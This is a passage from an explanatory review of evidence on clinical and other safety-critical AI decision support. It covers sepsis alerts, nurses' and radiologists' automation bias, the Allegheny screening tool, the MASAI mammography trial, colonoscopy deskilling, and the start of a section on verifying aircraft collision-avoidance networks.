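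The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases (last column of the table). Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although no alert could have given those patients much warning.

The researchers used orders for cultures and antibiotics to identify suspected infections under the Sepsis-3 definition, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would count as not having it. The evaluation therefore cannot measure how well the model finds the patients who need it most. Alerts may also have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived.

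Dutta and colleagues avoided this second difficulty by running the model in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. Under three common definitions of sepsis, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, so the same scores can look ordinary or excellent depending on the definition. Part of the original dispute between Epic and Michigan was also about how to define sepsis. At a balanced threshold under Sepsis-3, the model detected 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of its alerts were correct. The AUC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which suggests that the model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

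Many patients do not yet benefit from the improvements. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

Even an accurate sepsis alert won't help patients if staff ignore it or would have acted anyway. The best-known evidence that an alert can help comes from a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Roy Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients whom TREWS monitored in five hospitals, and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, according to Physician's Weekly. Among patients whom the system also marked as high risk,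 the difference was 4.5 percentage points, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

This was a cohort study, so the researchers observed patients without randomly assigning them to groups. Every patient had an alert, so the study compared quick confirmation with slow or no confirmation, not TREWS with ordinary care. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a ward that takes more than three hours to confirm an alert may be overwhelmed, and its patients could do worse for that reason. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the technology. The company's press release states that patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time, which presents an association as an effect of the alerts. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared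 the company's sepsis monitor in May 2026.

TREWS seems to have avoided much of the alert fatigue. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 7%, compared with 18% in the Michigan test of Epic's model. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. These figures are not directly comparable with Epic's, because a clinician who has just seen an alert may be more inclined to diagnose sepsis. At the request of staff, the system also waited for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert. Waiting gives less early warning but makes alerts more accurate, which probably helped TREWS keep its users' attention.

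After one hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues doubt this before-and-after comparison because it relied on billing codes and because greater awareness may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. Diagnosing milder cases can lower the death rate without saving any lives. For example, if 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and doctors then also diagnose 50 milder cases, of whom one dies, mortality falls from 20% to 14% and the odds of death fall by about a third.

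Some studies have used stronger designs, but most of them measured other outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which looked at the effects on care or patients. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine learning alert. Within an hour, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, which should save some lives, though how many is uncertain.

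A more decisive trial would randomly assign hospitals to show the alerts or run them silently, and compare deaths among all patients, so that changes in diagnosis could not affect the result. It would need to be even larger than Sweden's large randomised trial of AI in breast screening. If 3% of 100,000 patients have sepsis and a tenth of those die, cutting sepsis deaths by a fifth would save 60 lives. At the death rate in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, about 720 of the 100,000 would die of all causes, and a difference of 60 deaths between two groups of 100,000 could easily be due to chance.

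## The Ohio State nurse experiment: how people respond to right and wrong advice

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, tested how wrong predictions affect nurses' judgement. A trial of sepsis alerts could show whether software and staff together save lives, but not this effect. They gave nurses and nursing students predictions that ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. They published their paper in the journal npj Digital Medicine in June 2025 and explained it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

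In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, with a display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. Depending on the condition, the software added nothing to this display, a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations highlighting the relevant data, or both. Participants then rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

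Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the wrong prediction. The software drew the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo thinks overwhelmed the annotations.

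### How judgement can get more than 100% worse

A loss above 100% would be impossible if the score were the share of correct answers. The researchers instead compared changes in concern with how well participants told emergency and non-emergency patients apart without AI. For an emergency patient, the measure works roughly like this:

change = (concern with AI − concern without AI) / (average concern for emergencies − average concern for non-emergencies, both without AI)

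For a non-emergency patient the sign is reversed, because lower concern is then better.

Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for patients in no danger, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement raises concern for an emergency patient by 60% of that gap, or 1.8 points, to 8.8. A 100% loss lowers it by the full 3 points to 4, the usual rating for a patient in no danger. A 120% loss lowers it to 3.4, so nurses are less concerned about the emergency patient than they would normally be about a patient in no danger.

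The percentages depend on the size of the original gap. If the gap were only 1 point, a 120% loss would be a 1.2-point shift, which might not change what a nurse did.

The largest losses were also almost twice the largest gains. If a tool made only the best and worst kinds of predictions, nurses' average performance would still improve as long as the worst kind made up less than about 31% to 41% of the total, depending on which ends of the reported ranges apply. A tool could therefore badly mislead nurses on three in ten patients and still pass a test based on averages.

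### Why different strengths may not add up

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm did poorly on some patients whom nurses assessed easily on their own, so a team could in principle have combined the strengths of both. That would require the nurse to follow the algorithm when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, but further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when it was wrong. The prediction seemed to change how they thought about the patient. Morey and colleagues do not think they were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the software.

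An average can hide the damage. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 900 have problems the model recognises well and 100 have unusual symptoms it usually misreads.

| Patients | Nurse alone: correct | Model alone: correct | Nurse with model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 typical | 630 | 855 | 810 |
| 100 unusual | 95 | 10 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 725 | 865 | 840 |

The model raises the nurse's accuracy from 72.5% to 84%, but errors on the unusual patients rise from 5 to 70. If an error on an unusual patient does ten times as much harm as one on a typical patient, total harm rises from 320 units to 790. The model increases total harm whenever errors on unusual patients are more than about 2.8 times as harmful as errors on typical ones. A nurse who always knew when to follow the model would have been right about 950 of the 1,000 patients. Together, the nurse and the model do worse than the model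 alone, although the nurse is far better than the model with one group of patients.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same effect in a real experiment, in which 75% of the AI's advice was correct. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw written explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The extra information made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at recognising its mistakes. Those who saw it followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The share of appropriate responses still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

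### Testing people and machine together

Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose cases on which the AI performs well, moderately well and badly, measure how people perform with its help, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) presents two minimum requirements to meet before deploying AI in such settings: people and AI must be tested together, and the tests must cover the full range of AI performance. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the human factors society HFES, also calls for developers to test people and AI together.

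Testers have to choose the bad cases deliberately because a random sample may include none of them. If they know how common each kind of case is, they can still calculate an average afterwards, but they can't work out the results for the worst cases from an average.

The method is slower and more expensive than testing the software alone, and it needs considerable expertise. It also depends on finding cases where the model fails before the model goes into service. Morey and colleagues accept that no test can cover every situation, and they warn against simply patching each fault as it appears, since patches can create new faults. They would rather developers helped staff recognise unexpected failures and recover from them.

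### How far the nurse results apply

Most participants were undergraduates who took part through a course activity. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience, but the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff would respond. Experience may give some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports another experiment in which wrong AI labels misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than they misled beginners.

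The participants could not visit a patient or ask a colleague, and nobody suffered if they were wrong. Real consequences might make nurses more careful, but interruptions and fatigue on a real ward might make them less so. The experiment also had 462 participants but only ten patient cases, so the results for the most accurate and most misleading predictions may depend on the details of a few patients' records. The finding that wrong predictions do serious damage is therefore more certain than the exact percentages.

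### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates from public records how likely a child is to enter care or be named in another report. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of entering care is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

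After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, which made some scores too low and others too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

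The call workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. After its launch, they investigated 71% of cases whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, up from 58% before. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the call workers had chosen well.

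These results conflict less with the nurse experiment than they seem to. Morey and colleagues asked whether wrong advice leaves people worse off than no advice, while De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people follow wrong advice less often than right advice. The answer to both questions can be yes. If workers without a tool would have investigated 45% of the wrongly marked cases, the false mark would still have misled them in 12 cases out of 100. Nobody can check how many they would have investigated, because the researchers could not recreate the faulty scores for reports that came in before the launch.

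The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When investigation should have been mandatory, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points below the correct one. If low scores had reassured them, that rate should have fallen.

### What the call workers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the hotline workers heard the original call, had access to the family's records and time to check them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study could not separate these influences, but other experiments make some more plausible than others.

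The best candidate explanation for the difference is that the call workers had information independent of the tool. The nurses had patient data, but much of it was probably the same data the algorithm used. The call workers knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not take into account, and they could see a family's real history where the tool had a zero. The largest errors may have been the easiest to notice, since families with long records had the most entries that could go missing. Workers would not see such a discrepancy if a model misinterpreted correct data.

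Time alone does not seem to be enough to protect people from wrong advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy even though they could replay each heart recording as often as they liked.

Authority to overrule the tool can't explain the difference either. The nurses could enter any rating they wished, while the call workers needed approval to reject the tool's strongest recommendation. Extra effort of this kind usually discourages people from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took more work. Authority still matters in workplaces where staff have less freedom than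 the nurses did.

Earlier training may have helped too. If so, the protection could fade as the county hires workers who have always had a score. Researchers could test this by comparing new and experienced staff. They could also repeat the nurse experiment and give half the participants a bedside nurse's notes that the algorithm had not used.

The screening tool gave no reasons for its scores and did not show the data behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing this information might have let workers spot the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the tool's summary and stop opening the original records.

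### Do explanations help?

Some of the best recent evidence that explanations help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation, or a list of five possible diagnoses, did not significantly improve accuracy.

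Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their results support this only weakly. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of their answers, compared with 30.6% for those who saw only the diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of it in 80% of their answers. Part of the benefit of reasoning may have come from GPT-4's higher accuracy, since it was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but the reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only cases in which all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong.

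Explanations seem most useful when they make advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Medical advice often doesn't meet that condition, since a doctor may have to repeat most of the diagnosis to know whether the explanation is sound.

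Another approach is to show users reasons why the advice may be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. Showing counter-arguments only when trust was high reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% across groups of doctors and laypeople. Showing them every time helped less and sometimes did harm. The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system. Participants reported their trust after each case, which busy staff are unlikely to do, and the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour alone.

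### Training and forced delay

The Pakistani trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training shows that such training is not enough, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. The average drop of 14 percentage points in their scores may also understate the danger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. If the chatbot's errors harmed only those participants, their scores fell by about 20 points.

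*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. It measured automation bias by how often people switched from their own first answer to follow wrong advice. The rate was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. Military training may explain the difference, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice, so resisting wrong advice does not by itself make someone a good user of AI.

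Designers can also get people to think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait or record their own answer first. Gajos and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these methods also made people follow correct advice less often, which cancelled much of the benefit.

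Results since then have been mixed. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced overreliance by adding a ten-second pause at moments of high trust, but they tested it only on laypeople answering science questions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) let people choose when to see advice on whether two photographs showed the same man. Participants asked for it about a quarter of the time and then followed it more readily, so their overall accuracy did not change. Timing may also matter. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which early access to a chatbot helped people who were short of time but could impair the thinking of those who had enough.

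Schlicker and colleagues tested forced judgement under harder conditions. They told 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, that an AI for classifying heart sounds as normal or abnormal was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's.

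Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who answered first got 52% right, about the same as guessing, and the others got 65%. Yet the first answers did not get worse during the experiment, so physicians who answered first often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. An AI that fails completely within 40 cases is unrealistic, and in the last block the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture, which could have confused people. Still, making physicians answer first gave them no new evidence about whether they or the AI had made the mistake, whereas the traffic-light ratings in the later physician trial did.

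Only 12.5% of Schlicker's physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice, because they can monitor many cases at once. An AI that is right 90% of the time has only about a 1.3% chance of getting six or fewer right out of ten, so a program that compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses could reasonably have raised an alarm after the second block. But confirming a diagnosis may take days or weeks, and staff would keep receiving faulty advice in the meantime.

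## Breast screening in Sweden: a trial in which AI support worked

When radiologists miss a cancer at a breast screening, the error may go unnoticed for a year or two, so they cannot tell from daily experience whether new software is making them miss more. Researchers at Lund University therefore ran a trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer assigned each woman's images at random to AI-supported or ordinary reading, so the two groups were alike apart from chance differences.

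### One reader or two

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each one and clear the woman or recall her for further tests. Two radiologists discuss doubtful cases at a consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. That is a small gain for twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

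The trial used Transpara, software trained on more than 200,000 examinations. It gave each new examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots. Radiologists saw the score from the start but turned on the marks only after examining the images themselves. People made every recall decision, but radiologists had instructions to recall women whose examinations the software flagged as the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

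The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual 5. AI-supported reading found 6.1 per 1,000, and ordinary reading found 5.1. AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345. At 50 readings an hour, that saves about 740 hours of a radiologist's time.

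The table combines the full results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
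| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers, and the number of false alarms barely changed.

### Cancers between screenings

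The main outcome of the trial was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly after the screening, while others were already visible when it took place. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

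Interval cancers matter for safety because they include cancers that a second reader would have caught if there had been one, and they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Their number is also a fairer test than the number of cancers found at screening, which can rise because radiologists are finding harmless ones. Interval cancers are usually diagnosed after a symptom appears, so the diagnosis depends little on the software's output, unlike the sepsis diagnoses in some evaluations of alerts.

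Because AI support removed a reader from most examinations, the researchers first had to show that it did no serious damage. They designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The result was

1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18

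The method narrowly passed, because the upper end of the interval was below the limit of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with effects ranging from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The non-inferiority margin is a value judgement. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against the reading work saved, which makes sense where radiologists are scarce. A country with plenty of radiologists could reasonably require a margin of 10%, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority at that margin.

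### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm, so the woman is treated unnecessarily. The trial's figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, which brings the totals to 420 and 355 cancers. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Chance may explain part of the remaining difference of 65, and the rest are cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never.

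The higher sensitivity cannot settle this, because the formula is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

and a harmless cancer counts as a success. If radiologists had found 65 additional harmless cancers in the group without AI, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9% without helping anyone.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that screening found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, with AI and 45 without. The least aggressive kind of ductal in situ cancer, which is the most likely to be overdiagnosed, did not increase (three in each group), while the most aggressive kind rose from 20 to 32. Invasive cancers rose from 217 to 270, but 33 of the 53 extra cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly.

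*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, says the additional cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That is probably right for many of them, but the trial can't confirm it. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial's outcomes included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The next round of screening will provide more evidence, because if AI support found dangerous cancers early, the women who had it should then have fewer cancers than the other group, provided that both groups are screened the same way in that round.

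### Radiologists with deliberately wrong ratings

A laboratory experiment on the same task gave a much worse impression of AI support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

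| Experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Wrong advice reduced their correct ratings by 37 per 100 mammograms, compared with 60 for the inexperienced group, but they still misjudged most of the mammograms that the AI had rated wrongly.

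A smaller experiment suggests that experience can protect people better than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI falsely marked a bulge, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that experts are immune.

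### How both results can be true

The most obvious difference is how often the advice was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did not test radiologists without any AI rating, so suppose that a very experienced one would get 75% of the mammograms right alone. If e is the share of wrong advice, accuracy with the AI is

82.3% × (1 − e) + 45.5% × e

Accuracy falls to 71% when 30% of the AI's ratings are wrong, as in the experiment, but rises to 80% when only 5% are wrong. The AI helps whenever fewer than about one in five of its ratings are wrong, even though each wrong rating does as much damage as before.

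In MASAI, a reassuring score was rarely wrong. Among 36,815 examinations with scores of 1 to 9 in the interim data, radiologists found 36 cancers, or about 1 per 1,000. Some interval cancers also belong in this count. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the same version of Transpara gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10 in Norwegian data. If MASAI was similar, a little over half of its interval cancers had lower scores, and a score below 10 was falsely reassuring in about 2 examinations per 1,000.

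Most of the software's high scores were false alarms, but radiologists handled them well. In the interim data, the software flagged 490 examinations as riskiest. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women and found cancer in 136. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 recalls, increasing the AI group's total by over a third. The form of the advice probably helped. The software marked places in the image that radiologists could look at again, whereas a BI-RADS rating is a finished judgement that they can only accept or reject. Radiologists also knew that most high scores were not cancers, and they learned the results when recalled women had further tests.

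The order of the steps probably mattered less. MASAI's radiologists looked at the images before they saw the marks, but answering first did not protect the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI. MASAI's radiologists also saw the score from the beginning. Lång and colleagues wanted it to make them more willing to clear low-risk images and more alert with high-risk ones. They were trying to use automation bias, which works as long as the score is usually right.

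The AI support works against a woman whose cancer gets a low score, because she loses the second reader and the remaining one has a reason to expect no cancer. MASAI measured the average benefit over all women, which a few such cases barely affect, while Dratsch and colleagues measured how readers respond when the AI is wrong. The trial therefore does not replace testing readers and the AI together on cases where the AI fails.

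The researchers could get closer to an answer from data they already have. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that newer software could be tested on them. Running the original software on the images from the group without AI would show which of that group's cancers would have received a low score. The researchers could then compare the share of low-score cancers that radiologists found at screening in each group. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, but the comparison could not separate the effect of the score from the effect of losing the second reader.

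### Skill without the software

Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI over time, once they have heard that it is safe. The best-known evidence that AI support can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

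In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less attentive when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

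Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says the heavier workload could explain the fall, and doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

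The study's figures add to the doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. In pooled trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had only lost unaided skill, their detection rate with the software should have been well above the old rate. Either the doctors searched less carefully both with and without the software, or something else lowered detection after it was introduced. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

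A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, though the results don't rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the difference from the start almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped.

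If the Polish effect is real, AI seems to raise detection in the second period, from 22.4% to 25.3%, only because unaided detection had dropped. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. MASAI could have had the same problem, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which. But without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women during the trial, about as many as the programme had found before it, so there is no sign that their unaided reading got worse.

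In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand a task to a reliable tool may make better use of their attention elsewhere. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the software off. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

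A screening programme needs enough radiologists to read without AI, as well as radiologists who have kept the skill to do so. Software failures left 342 examinations in MASAI without a score, and radiologists read them in the ordinary way. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not do that during a long outage, because ordinary screening required 79% more readings than screening with AI.

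### Other hospitals, other versions

All the mammograms in MASAI came from one make of machine and were read at one unit in Malmö, mostly by experienced radiologists. The radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region. In Germany, two radiologists read independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so replacing one of them might do more harm there.

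Results also depend on how a programme uses the software. Hernström and colleagues describe a Swedish and a Hungarian study in which AI raised cancer detection by only 4 to 5%. In a Spanish study, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose and radiologists' reading workload did not fall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, tested in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send a case to the consensus meeting by itself. This makes the software an independent barrier, in line with Hansson's principle, but it does not reduce the radiologists' reading.

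Screening software can perform badly at a new hospital, as Epic's sepsis model did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system found more cancers than the first reader in past British mammograms. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset its thresholds. In MASAI, too, the software should have given a score of 10 to about a tenth of the women but gave it to 7.2%. Women with that score get a second reader, so a hospital where fewer women receive it would save more work but leave more cancers to a single radiologist.

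New versions raise the same question. MASAI's main result came nearly five years after its first participant enrolled, and by then ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, had replaced version 1.7. In the Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions gave that score to about the same share of interval cancers. This suggests that the update is at least as good at choosing who needs two readers. A test on stored images takes far less time than a trial, but it cannot show whether radiologists will respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones.

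## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a neural network will not advise

A computer can sometimes prove that a small neural network with only a few inputs never gives a particular piece of bad advice. The best-studied examples are experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. By contrast, a hospital has to test each new version of its mammogram screening software, because nobody can work out in advance what the software will output for every possible mammogram.

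Collision avoidance systems are the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and are most active in the final minute before a possible collision. Airliners carry TCAS, which follows rules written by engineers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and follow its advice. But TCAS raises many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and changing one rule can have effects that are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of scores. ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft.

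### A table too large for the aircraft

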